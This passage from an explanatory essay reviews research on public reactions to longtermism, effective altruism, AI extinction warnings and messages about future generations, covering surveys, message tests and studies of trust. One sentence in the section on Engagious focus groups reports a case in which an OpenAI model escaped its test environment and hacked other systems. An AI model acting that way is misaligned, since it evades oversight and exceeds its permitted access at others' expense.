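Before publishing, the researchers set up six questions about the results on Manifold, a prediction market. Traders got four wrong. They wrongly expected the British to prefer effective giving to both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction. They also wrongly expected more interest in learning about pandemic preparedness than about AI safety. They were right that Americans would like the term "existential risk reduction" more than "longtermism". But the traders were only 62–72%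 confident. If those probabilities were accurate and the questions independent, they would still get four or more wrong about one time in eleven. The markets are therefore weak evidence that nobody can predict such results, but they are a reason to test messages before relying on intuition.

### Why did people like longtermism less?

Moss gave several possible reasons. "Longtermism" may sound like an ideology because it ends in "ism", and its meaning isn't obvious. The description of longtermism was also more abstract. It mentioned no particular danger and put the benefits far in the future, whereas the description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. Respondents were also comparing a moral view with a field of practical work. A more concrete description of longtermism might have been more popular.

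People also rated the items side by side, which encourages comparison. Someone who gives AI safety a 6 may give longtermism a 4 to show which they prefer, even if they would have given it a 5 had they rated it alone. People who find a longtermist's talk or website usually see only one of these names. Moss said that estimating how many people each name would attract then requires a study that shows each participant only one.

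The respondents judged words and ideas without a speaker presenting them, so their answers show what they liked, but not whether they would trust a longtermist or what they think longtermists want.

Rethink Priorities collected written comments that might explain the ratings and promised to discuss them in a later post. That post was still a draft in March 2025, according to the project's Manifund funding page, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*. The next published experiments tested slogans for effective altruism. *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) found that people responded less well to slogans containing "doing good better" than to ones about doing "the most good", and a second experiment confirmed this. Later studies were to focus on AI and effective altruism, and the funding page lists no larger repeat of the longtermism test.

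An earlier pilot at Rethink Priorities measured whether people agreed with the argument for longtermism, not whether they liked it. DM's *Longtermism summary* reports that respondents read one argument that our top priority should be people who are suffering today, and another that the distant future matters much more than anything else. On average, they agreed with the first and were near the midpoint on the second. DM suspected that many were unsure what to think of the second. It was a strong version of longtermism, so we can learn little from this result about the weaker claim that MacAskill prefers to promote.

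The same pilot separated two attitudes that lead people away from longtermism. Some people think those alive now should come first. Others doubt that we can influence the distant future, or expect that we would only make it worse. Both attitudes helped predict whether people preferred spending on present needs to spending on the future. A better name would not answer either objection, but a speaker could address the doubt about influence with an example of something that would work.

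### Why people rejected the 2023 warning

Alexander's advice got a large public test in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. According to the statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention future generations. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

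In a survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives these themes, with some answers counted under more than one:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
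|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of these themes is about the signatories' motives. The researchers listed a theme that only two people mentioned, so they would probably have listed suspicion of the signatories if more than a handful had expressed it. One published answer does criticise the people giving the warning, but for watching too many science-fiction films. Another respondent's worry about power was that governments would use AI against their own citizens.

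This is a little surprising, because the signatories included people who were getting rich from AI and might benefit from rules that kept out competitors. But, as in the exercise for British teenagers, the question focused on the claim rather than the people making it. People may also not know, or not admit, why they disagree. The study shows that Americans could easily find other reasons to reject the warning, but some of them may also have distrusted the signatories.

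Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison might have reduced agreement with the signatories without reducing support for any policy, since someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear war may still want governments to regulate it. Younger respondents were especially likely to say that other problems mattered more (43%, against 28% of older respondents), often mentioning climate change. These views date from 2023, when one respondent dismissed the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Those who thought AI was not yet a threat may have changed their minds since.

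### Do extinction warnings distract people or persuade them?

Critics often claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, and Crary's argument that longtermism gives cover to AI companies depends partly on this claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the New York Times.

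Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People rated these harms as more likely than existential risks whichever headlines they read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. The overall conclusion seems right for individual readers in the minutes after reading, but Crary is concerned with companies, donors and institutes.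 The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether existential risk draws funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from immediate harms.

Longer texts can move opinion further. In an American experiment from May 2024, about 3,000 people read either a short definition of AI or the definition followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. One article described AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described its risks in the same areas. The risks were mostly everyday harms, not extinction. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. It raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits had weaker effects on expectations and support for development,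 and did not reduce support for regulation.

The article about risks also reduced people's confidence that science solves problems instead of creating new ones, by 0.22 points. This does not show that people trusted scientists less, because someone who believes a scientist's warning about AI should become more inclined to think that science creates problems. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not do this in the control group, so the people who remained in the article groups may have been more patient than those in the control group.

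Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found that it hardly did. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons.

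After reading the articles, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the data fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, where the data fit a change about 37 times better than no change. But the evidence was too weak to show whether their views changed on the risk of humans losing control of AI, which is central to most warnings of extinction by AI. The result on testing is less solid because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading. If the later questions invited more doubt, measured confidence would have fallen even without the articles.

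*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics educator, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

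About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who agreed with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

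The book's title didn't put these people off, but they had chosen to attend a talk about the book. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, so this audience was unusually sympathetic. The study had no control group, Soares was both the speaker and one of its authors, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The results exclude another 40 people who answered only the survey before the talk, and anyone who left in irritation would be among them.

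### Getting people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to relate to something that no one has experienced.

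These explanations draw on earlier research in psychology, and a ranking of messages can't show which is right. The emphasis on avoiding death is also hard to reconcile with the public's strong reaction to stories about teenagers and AI-related suicide, which the paper uses as an example of effective communication. Lack of personal experience seems a better explanation, and it fits the paper's account of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which affected viewers who had lived through the Second World War or grown up with pictures of Hiroshima.

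A larger British experiment had a similar result. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had proposed experiments to compare messages about AI in Britain and the United States. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial that the organisation ran in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction was the least mobilising, with a score of 14 out of 100. The post adds that the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew only about 300 people in London. That is weak evidence about the message, because PauseAI's size, demands and choice of tactic could all explain the turnout.

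Neither ranking shows that a warning of extinction does harm. The warning that finishes last can still make people more willing to act than reading nothing would. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, Americans ranked extinction among the top reasons for not developing advanced AI, and 64% wanted an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). But the poll asked them to rate a list of reasons, and people can agree with a reason they are shown and never think about it again.

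Advocates may be able to combine messages about present harms with warnings of future catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to four groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with future catastrophes. Engagious reports that this order worked with all four groups. But focus groups are small, and to show that the order matters, the firm would have to play the same material to other people in a different order.

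Choosing messages this way can itself make people suspicious. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns about everyday harms partly because these could build public demand for measures against the larger risks. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Its writer deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their honesty. To this critic, an advocate who privately fears extinction but talks about jobs because jobs test better would look like a propagandist.

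Rethink Priorities says in a footnote to its pilots that advocates should not disguise their beliefs to suit an audience, and that testing can help them explain those beliefs without needlessly putting people off. Readers of the published studies can judge this, but the research team said on its funding page that more than 80% of its projects were private commissions. Outsiders therefore usually cannot see which messages an organisation tested, or what it believed before it saw the results.

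## How do people judge someone who puts future people first?

Most message tests measure reactions to words, ideas and warnings. Listeners also judge the speaker, and longtermists have the unusual priority of helping people who do not exist yet, sometimes with money that could save someone today. Many of the British teenagers who applied for the fellowship objected to this.

*What We Owe the Present*, a 2024 preprint by the psychologists Kyle Fiore Law, Stylianos Syropoulos, Liane Young and Brendan O'Connor, listed by Boston College's Morality Lab, examines how people judge the morality of helping the distant future. A later paper on poverty by Law and colleagues cites it for a finding about zero-sum choices, in which present people lose whatever future people gain. People judged choices that favoured the future particularly harshly, even when these did more for human welfare than helping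 the present would have.

Longtermists usually defend their priority by saying how much more good it does. This finding suggests that the defence is not enough to win approval. But research on people who help strangers shows that approval of a choice can differ from trust in the person who makes it.

### Helping a relative or helping more strangers

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 participants in all. Consequentialists believe that we should do whatever has the best consequences, counting everyone equally. The studies separate two things this can involve, instrumental harm (hurting someone to help a larger number of people) and impartial beneficence (giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as your mother's). Longtermists rely mainly on impartial beneficence, extended to people not yet born, but Torres fears that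 they will end up accepting instrumental harm.

In one of the studies, about 190 people read about someone who could spend money or time on either a family member or a greater number of strangers. Most participants favoured the family member, by 81% when the choice was about money and 55% when it was about time. They did not think either choice was wrong. They then rated the person's character:

| Trait | Advantage for the person who helped family (*d*) | Chance that this person gets the higher rating |
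|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 1.61 | about 87% |
| Warm | 0.81 | about 72% |
| Reliable | 0.59 | about 66% |
| Trustworthy | 0.37 | about 60% |
| Moral | no detectable difference | about 50% |

The middle column is the difference between the average ratings, divided by how much individual ratings typically vary. The last column converts this into the probability of superiority, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

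Participants saw the person who helped strangers as just as moral but somewhat less trustworthy, with no reliable difference in perceived competence. In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, the lower trust most likely reflects doubts about benevolence, because participants could reasonably wonder what such a person would do for a friend.

People preferred someone partial to family over someone impartial as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. They judged people who endorsed instrumental harm (harming some people for the greater good) more harshly than people who were impartial. Those who endorsed it seemed less moral as well as less trustworthy, and participants entrusted them with less money in economic games.

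*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021) tested trust in leaders using dilemmas from the Covid pandemic, with nearly 24,000 participants in 22 countries. Participants trusted leaders less if they endorsed instrumental harm, but more if they endorsed impartial beneficence, such as sending medicine wherever it was most needed instead of reserving it for their own citizens. The same pattern appeared when participants chose a leader to take charge of a charitable donation.

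An advocate who wants public money spent on pandemic prevention is more like a political leader than a spouse, so these results are encouraging for longtermists. But longtermists should be careful about relying on them, because the foreigners in the dilemmas were alive and in obvious need, and neither set of experiments asked about future people.

### Sacrificing someone and failing to help them

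Harming one person to help others may make someone seem unpredictable. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability*, describes six studies comparing someone who sacrifices one person to spare five from harm with someone who does nothing. Participants thought the person who made the sacrifice was less predictable and less moral. The result also held among the Dani, an indigenous people of Papua. Someone who refuses to harm anyone for any reason is easier to predict than someone who will do it whenever the benefits are large enough, because others can't be sure that they won't be the ones harmed.

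A willingness to sacrifice people is also poor evidence of concern for humanity, so someone who distrusts a speaker for seeming willing to do so is not overlooking a sign of kindness. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* compared people's answers to such dilemmas with how strongly they identified with all of humanity and how much they would hypothetically donate to people in developing countries. Those who accepted the sacrifice tended, if anything, to have attitudes that conflicted with real concern for the greater good.

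Most longtermist choices involve no such sacrifice. A donor who funds pandemic research instead of bednets leaves somebody without a net but doesn't use that person as a means. Preemptive violence for the sake of future generations would be instrumental harm. Torres's essay moves from a choice about whom to save to the question of whether any means would be off-limits. Listeners could easily make the same move, and a speaker who talks only about the size of the future gives them no reason not to.

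### Why do people object to helping the future?

One explanation is that people notice who gets left out. *Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) examined cases in which someone helped a socially distant person at the expense of someone closer. Participants found this less morally acceptable. They also thought worse of the helper's relationships, which made them less willing to cooperate with the helper. The effect on moral acceptability remained when both possible recipients lived equally far away, so physical distance does not explain it.

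Everett and colleagues found that people who helped strangers instead of family were not seen as less moral. Their participants rated the person's character, whereas Law, Campbell and Gaesser's judged the decision to help. Both sets of studies found that this choice harmed the helper's relationship with those judging them. This is relevant to longtermists because people not yet born are even more distant than living strangers.

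Another explanation is that people don't think the future-oriented choice does more good. In six studies with 5,095 people, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) found that both uncertainty and the number of generations in between reduced the value people placed on future lives. According to the paper's subtitle, together they make a life today worth more than ten tomorrow. Suppose a donor saves five future people instead of one living person, believing this does five times as much good. Someone who gives a future life one tenth of the weight of a present one would think it does half as much good as saving the living person.

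Some of this discount is sensible, because a promise to save people in 200 years is more likely to fail than a promise to save someone this week. A speaker can respond by giving evidence that the plan will work. The discount for generations reflects a moral disagreement, because longtermists deny that a person's date of birth affects how much they matter.

*Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports a survey that asked people how many future lives they would have to improve to make up for not improving 1,000 present ones. Among those who answered with a whole number, about 93% of people under 35 gave a number above 1,000, compared with about 74% of older people. Older respondents were therefore more likely, on this question, to value a future life at least as highly as a present one. On another question, they were slightly more inclined than younger people to put the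 present first, so the survey offers little basis for aiming different messages at different ages.

Feelings probably affect these judgments too. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) found in four experiments with 4,698 people that participants felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now. Listeners who feel almost nothing for people in the year 3000 may doubt that a speaker feels much for them, and may suspect another motive, such as money, status or power. The experiments did not test whether low empathy leads to this suspicion.

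Listeners may care less about future people because they are distant in time or because they are strangers. Law, Amormino and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, a preregistered study of 5,801 people. Participants' general tendency to care less about strangers predicted their judgments about future generations better than their tendency to care less about later events did. This suggests that describing future people as somebody's grandchildren should help more than choosing a nearer date. The finding fits the private message tests that MacAskill cited, in which two of the three most successful messages mentioned the audience's own descendants.

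### How much moral concern do future people get?

People care very little about future generations compared with almost anyone else. In five studies with 1,652 people, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024, *Moral Future-Thinking*) found that participants were more willing to help present people than future ones, and felt more obligation and concern towards them. *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026) compares future generations with groups that already receive little concern, such as marginalised human outgroups, animals and plants. Across 15 studies, future generations consistently ranked below these groups.

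The researchers also varied how participants could express concern. In some studies, participants could give every group a high rating. In others, giving more to one group meant giving less to another. Future generations came last in both kinds of study, even among participants who normally care deeply about them. The researchers conclude that this happens because future people seem distant, rather than because participants believe concern is limited.

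Future people came last even without a trade-off, but this doesn't rule out trade-offs as the problem. The studies measured concern for future people, not opinions of those who try to help them, and the two can differ. Someone who rarely thinks about stray dogs may still trust the person who runs the local shelter, but would probably think less of that person if the shelter's money had come from a children's hospital.

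### What longtermists report about themselves

*Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) found, in six studies with 4,032 people, that those with strong longtermist beliefs reported more concern than others for both future generations and present people, including members of outgroups. These self-reports are one way to check the suspicion that longtermists neglect the living. According to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, which reviews this work, people with strong longtermist beliefs also attribute more human-like capacities to outgroups, and so seem less prone to dehumanise them.

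In this research, a "longtermist" is anyone who scores high on a questionnaire called the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. *The Case for Longtermism*, a paper about climate action by Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), puts the share of Americans who qualify at roughly 25%. Only 5% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they had heard of longtermism. The questionnaire therefore mostly identifies members of the public who care about future generations, and few of them can have any connection with the movement that Torres and Crary criticise.

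Many of these people probably do not put the future first, either. In the 2026 paper, future generations ranked last even among people who care deeply about them, which is compatible with the results of the six studies. A high scorer might rate an outgroup 7 and future people 6, while someone else rates them 5 and 3. The high scorer cares more about both groups, but both respondents rank future people below the outgroup.

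### Caring more and still choosing the future

Longtermists may care more than average about people alive today, and those people may still be right that longtermists would pass them over for future people. In a made-up example, two people can each save either one living stranger or ten future people. The weights show how much each of them cares about one person, where 1 is their concern for a close relative.

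| | Typical person | Longtermist |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to a living stranger | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight given to each future person | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Value of saving one living stranger | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value of saving ten future people | 0.1 | 3 |
| Choice | The living stranger | The ten future people |

The longtermist cares three times as much about the living stranger, and values that stranger twice as highly as any one future person. The longtermist still chooses the future people, because there are ten of them and together they outweigh the stranger. An observer would see the choice but not how much the longtermist values each person, and might conclude that the longtermist does not care about people today.

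With these weights, the longtermist would also save the ten future people rather than a close relative, since 3 is greater than 1. Most people with such attitudes would presumably make an exception for their family, but a listener who hears only the arithmetic cannot tell whether the speaker would. In Everett and colleagues' studies, choosing strangers over family made people seem disloyal.

According to the review of this research, people who score high on the questionnaire also tend to make more utilitarian decisions. So they may have both the broad concern that makes a leader seem trustworthy and a way of reasoning that makes others nervous. When a longtermist talks about expected lives saved per dollar, the audience hears much more of the reasoning than the concern.

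Some philosophers doubt that goodwill towards present people would much affect longtermists' decisions. Justice Everywhere's *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* argues that longtermists have no clear way to give priority to people in need today without abandoning central parts of their theory. This objection has more force against strong longtermism than against the weaker view. But supporters of the weaker view still have to divide a budget, and saying that they care about people today as well does not settle how to divide it.

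### Can the questionnaires be trusted?

The results may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. Some people tend to agree with statements and give high ratings, so they would score highly on longtermist beliefs and also report a lot of concern for the poor, foreigners and animals. Others want to look compassionate, which would have the same effect, and respondents can give every group a 7 without giving anything up. Either habit could produce a link between concern for the future and concern for the present, even if the two were unrelated.

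Zero-sum scoring partly removes this problem, because a person who gives one group more has to give another group less. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) used it with data from 8,775 people. Those who showed more concern for future people showed less for ingroup members, the people with whom they had most in common. Critics who say that longtermists neglect the world's poor may therefore be right that some living people lose out, but in this study those people were the ingroup. Partiality towards the ingroup is also what listeners seem to look for when deciding whom to trust.

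Zero-sum scoring is also flawed because it forces respondents to take concern away from someone, even if they would not do so in real life. A parent, for example, can start caring about future generations without loving their children any less.

People's actions are better evidence of their concern for the living than their survey answers. *Concern for Future Generations Predicts Present-Day Extraordinary Altruism* examined organ donation, which requires a sacrifice from the donor and helps someone who needs it now. In three studies, people who cared more about the far future were also more likely to donate an organ or to express interest in doing so. One of the studies compared living donors with similar people who had not donated.

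The donors' kindness still does not show that the movement can be trusted. Donating a kidney does not require anyone to choose between present and future people, so it cannot show what donors would do if they had to. It also offers little reassurance about an organisation with a large budget, because Crary's complaint is about accountability, which personal kindness does not provide.

### Does the concern cost trust, or the trade-off?

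The evidence suggests that people object mainly to the trade-off between present and future people. They think less of choices that help the future at the expense of the present, and they are less willing to cooperate with someone who helps distant people at the expense of closer ones. By contrast, impartial concern for strangers can make a leader more trusted. People also feel little concern for future generations, but this looks more like indifference to the cause than hostility towards its supporters. The low ratings for longtermism in Rethink Priorities' pilots could reflect indifference or hostility.

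These conclusions come from combining studies that measured different things, and a single experiment could test them together. Participants would read about an official who spends $10 million on preventing pandemics. Half would read that the money came from a programme that provides bednets, and half that it came from an unused reserve. Within each half, some would read that the main beneficiaries are alive today, and others that they will be born after 2200. If participants trusted the official less for taking money from bednets, whoever benefited, the trade-off would explain the loss of trust. If they trusted the official less for helping people born after 2200 even when the money came from the reserve, concern for the future would reduce trust by itself.

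Listeners may infer the trade-off even when a speaker leaves it out of the message. In their paper on climate action, Syropoulos and colleagues note that longtermists' emphasis on a larger future population implies moving resources away from people today, even if nobody says so. When a shared-project message uses "we" to give everyone a stake in the future, listeners still have to guess who will give up resources, and people who already have too little may guess that it will be them. An expert-project message has a further difficulty because the experts would decide whose needs come second.

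Choosing policies with a small trade-off and saying where the money will come from would help more. Shulman and Thornley's prevention programme is an example, because about four-fifths of the benefits they count go to Americans already alive. In their paper on poverty, Law and colleagues also suggest treating relief of present hardship as a way to build support for the future. Among 144 countries, the poorer and more unequal ones scored lower on concern for future generations and on farsighted policies. In an experiment with 1,264 Americans, people randomly given more resources allocated more to future generations, but not a larger share.

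The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of countries, which differ in many other ways. But it does not show that fighting poverty is the cheapest way to protect the future, so a donor with $4,000 still has to decide whether to spend it on bednets. A speaker who tells that donor there is no conflict between present and future people risks losing the donor's trust, because this is the one claim the donor can easily check.

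## Does it help to show people how many others care about the future?

"We all have a stake in this" is partly a claim about other people, and listeners may not believe it. Someone who cares about future generations but thinks few others do could find the line wishful, or take "we" to mean the speaker's friends. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a shared mistake about what most other people think. The mistake can sustain itself because people who believe they are in a minority tend to keep quiet, which makes their view seem rarer than it is.

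A speaker could try to correct the mistake by giving the true figure. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues describe three ways this might work. People who already hold the view may feel free to say so. They may also decide that acting is worthwhile because enough others will join in. Doubters may change their minds, taking the number of believers as a sign that the belief is right. Listeners don't have to trust the speaker more for any of this to happen, but they do have to believe the figure.

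### How wrong are people about each other?

In July 2024, a team of psychologists asked 1,000 American adults, weighted to match the population, for their views on 20 measures to protect future generations. Every measure had majority support overall. The least popular, at 69.9%, was a law to replace fossil fuels with renewable energy, the only measure without majority support among Republicans. Two measures tied for the most support at 86.8%, including a committee to check that the government spends money for future generations honestly and successfully.

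A few weeks later, another 1,000 adults guessed what percentage of Americans supported each measure. Average support across the 20 measures was about 80%, but the average guess was about 41%. The average guess for each measure was 28 to 46 percentage points too low, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally wrong. Even the fifth of respondents who cared most about the distant future guessed only 52% on average.

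The real gap is probably smaller than this. The researchers counted "somewhat support" as support, on a six-point scale with no neutral option, and the people guessing may have been thinking of firmer supporters. Many of the measures were also hard to oppose. Few people would object to honest spending on future generations, for example, and the descriptions gave no costs. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to underestimate large proportions of anything. The 20 measures were the most popular of 50 that the researchers had piloted, so some of the error may come from this general tendency and have nothing to do with the future.

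Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, studied how far ahead people's concern extends. About 500 Americans placed the present generation and each of the next 50, counting 25 years per generation, inside or outside their circle of moral concern. They also said how many future generations society and elected officials should keep in mind. Another 500 or so guessed the average answers.

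| Question | Average answer (generations) | Average guess (generations) | Difference in years | Size of difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far does moral concern extend? | 28.1 | 21.1 | about 174 | 0.35 |
| How many should society consider? | 16.8 | 13.3 | about 89 | 0.25 |
| How many should elected officials consider? | 15.6 | 12.6 | about 74 | 0.24 |

These differences are much smaller than those for the 20 measures, where *d* ranged from 0.93 to 1.70. In an article for The Conversation (2026), Law and Syropoulos suggest that people underestimate others' concern because they rarely hear it in everyday conversation, the media or political debate.

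Few Americans gave an answer close to the average of 28 generations, or 700 years. Answers could run from 0 to 50, and their standard deviation was 21. The maximum possible with this average is about 25, which would require everyone to answer either 0 or 50, so many answers were near one end of the scale or the other. The count also included generations that respondents placed at the outermost fringe of their concern. People can have some concern for those born in 2700 and still, as other studies found, rank future generations below almost everyone else.

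### Does the true figure change minds?

The psychologists who studied the 20 measures then tried to correct people's underestimates of public support. They asked 796 Americans to guess the support for ten measures whose popularity people had badly underestimated. Half of the participants, chosen at random, then saw bar charts of the actual support and were told the figures were accurate. Finally, everyone guessed again and rated their own support.

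People who had seen the charts estimated public support at 76.3% on average, compared with 50.3% among those who had not. This shows only that they had read the charts and believed them. But their own support was also higher, at 5.03 against 4.71 on the six-point scale (*d* = 0.37). If we pick one person at random from each group, there is about a 60% chance that the one who saw the charts is more supportive.

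That is a good result for a few bar charts. But people who hadn't seen them were already, on average, more than "somewhat" supportive, so the charts may have made supporters keener without winning over many opponents. Participants also rated the measures straight after seeing the charts. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped for, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

Research on climate change gives reasons for caution. Shortly before Germany's 2021 election, Barnfield and colleagues surveyed 2,801 people and showed half of them real polls in which large majorities supported climate action. Two weeks later, those who had seen the polls still estimated public support for climate policies 2 to 3 points higher than the others did. Among people whose estimates had been lowest, the difference was up to 8 points. But the polls had no detectable effect on people's own policy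 views or their plans to fly less or switch energy supplier, even immediately afterwards. However, Germans' estimates were already roughly right on average, so the polls had less to correct than the American charts did.

Geiger and colleagues studied 11 countries where people did underestimate how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling believers the true figure had no effect on their willingness to change their lifestyle or on their support for government action. It may have made them slightly more willing to express their opinion, by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The American charts may have worked better because they showed the popularity of the same measures that people then rated, whereas this figure was about a belief and most of the outcomes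 were about what to do.

Some experiments have found changes in behaviour. The Nation (2025) describes one in which Americans guessed that 61% of people thought citizens should try to fight climate change. Those who learned that the true figure was 79% donated $16 more each. In an experiment on carbon taxes, learning the true level of support did not change donations by people who had underestimated it, and it reduced donations by people who had overestimated it. However, the information made participants willing to attend a discussion of climate policy for a smaller reward.

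Accurate figures on how many others care may therefore be better at getting people to speak up than at changing their minds, although the evidence for this is thin. They can also backfire when they are lower than people expected. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, a preprint, reports that people overestimate some kinds of public engagement in climate action and underestimate others.

### Moral arguments and role-play

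Advocates could instead try to increase people's own concern for the future. The team behind the bar charts tested a thought exercise adapted from MacAskill's book. Participants imagined dropping and breaking a glass bottle on a forest path, then hearing a child coming. They said whether they would pick up the pieces, then read that it makes no difference whether the child gets cut next week or in a century, because "harm is harm, whenever it occurs." After reading three principles close to MacAskill's premises, they spent a few minutes writing about what they could do for future people.

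In a representative sample of 1,004 Americans, the exercise increased concern for future generations (*d* = 0.32) but had no clear effect on support for ten measures to protect them (*d* = 0.06). In an earlier online sample of 975 people, the effect on support was larger (*d* = 0.21). The pooled effect is small but statistically significant (*d* = 0.13). The effect on support in the representative sample also became significant when the researchers adjusted for age, social status, religiosity and politics, so the exercise probably increases support a little.

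The researchers did not test the charts and the exercise in one experiment, so the scores of 0.37 for the charts and 0.06 for the exercise don't show that popularity persuades people far better than moral argument. They tested the charts on an online panel, using measures whose popularity people had badly misjudged, whereas the exercise used measures of middling popularity. The exercise scored higher, at 0.21, on the same panel, though the charts may still be more effective.

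The exercise also took participants much longer than reading a bar chart, and role-play takes longer still. In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025), some participants imagined that a new bipartisan law had put them in charge of a "Future Generations Committee". They read the same three principles and wrote a speech about the committee's goals. In an experiment with 1,582 Americans, the role-play and the thought exercise each increased moral concern for future people by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The role-play also increased concern for marginalised groups alive today.

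In a second experiment, 1,588 people divided 100 points of moral concern among different groups, so a gain for future generations meant fewer points for others. People who had done neither task gave their family, friends and acquaintances 65.9 points, compared with 61.4 after the role-play and 62.8 after the thought exercise. The shares for outgroups and nature did not fall. When Law and colleagues repeated the thought exercise in five other countries, it raised the share for future generations by only one point, from about 10 to 11.

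The role-play results are less reliable because many people seem to have quit when asked to write a speech. Random assignment should have put about a third of participants in each group, but role-players made up only 28% of those who finished the first experiment and 26% of those who finished the second. Those who stayed may have cared more about the future to begin with.

Imagining yourself as head of a committee is also very different from hearing that someone else will run it. The role-play casts participants as the experts in an expert-project frame, with power over policy and a reason to think the job worthwhile, so it can't show how they would feel about a longtermist in that job.

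### Costs, distrust and the person quoting the figure

None of the 20 American measures mentioned a cost to people today. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues included one when they surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China for *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (2020). Most respondents said they cared about future generations, and many would accept a somewhat lower standard of living to help them. But many did not support policies to reduce global warming or the national debt when told that these would impose costs on people today and benefit people later.

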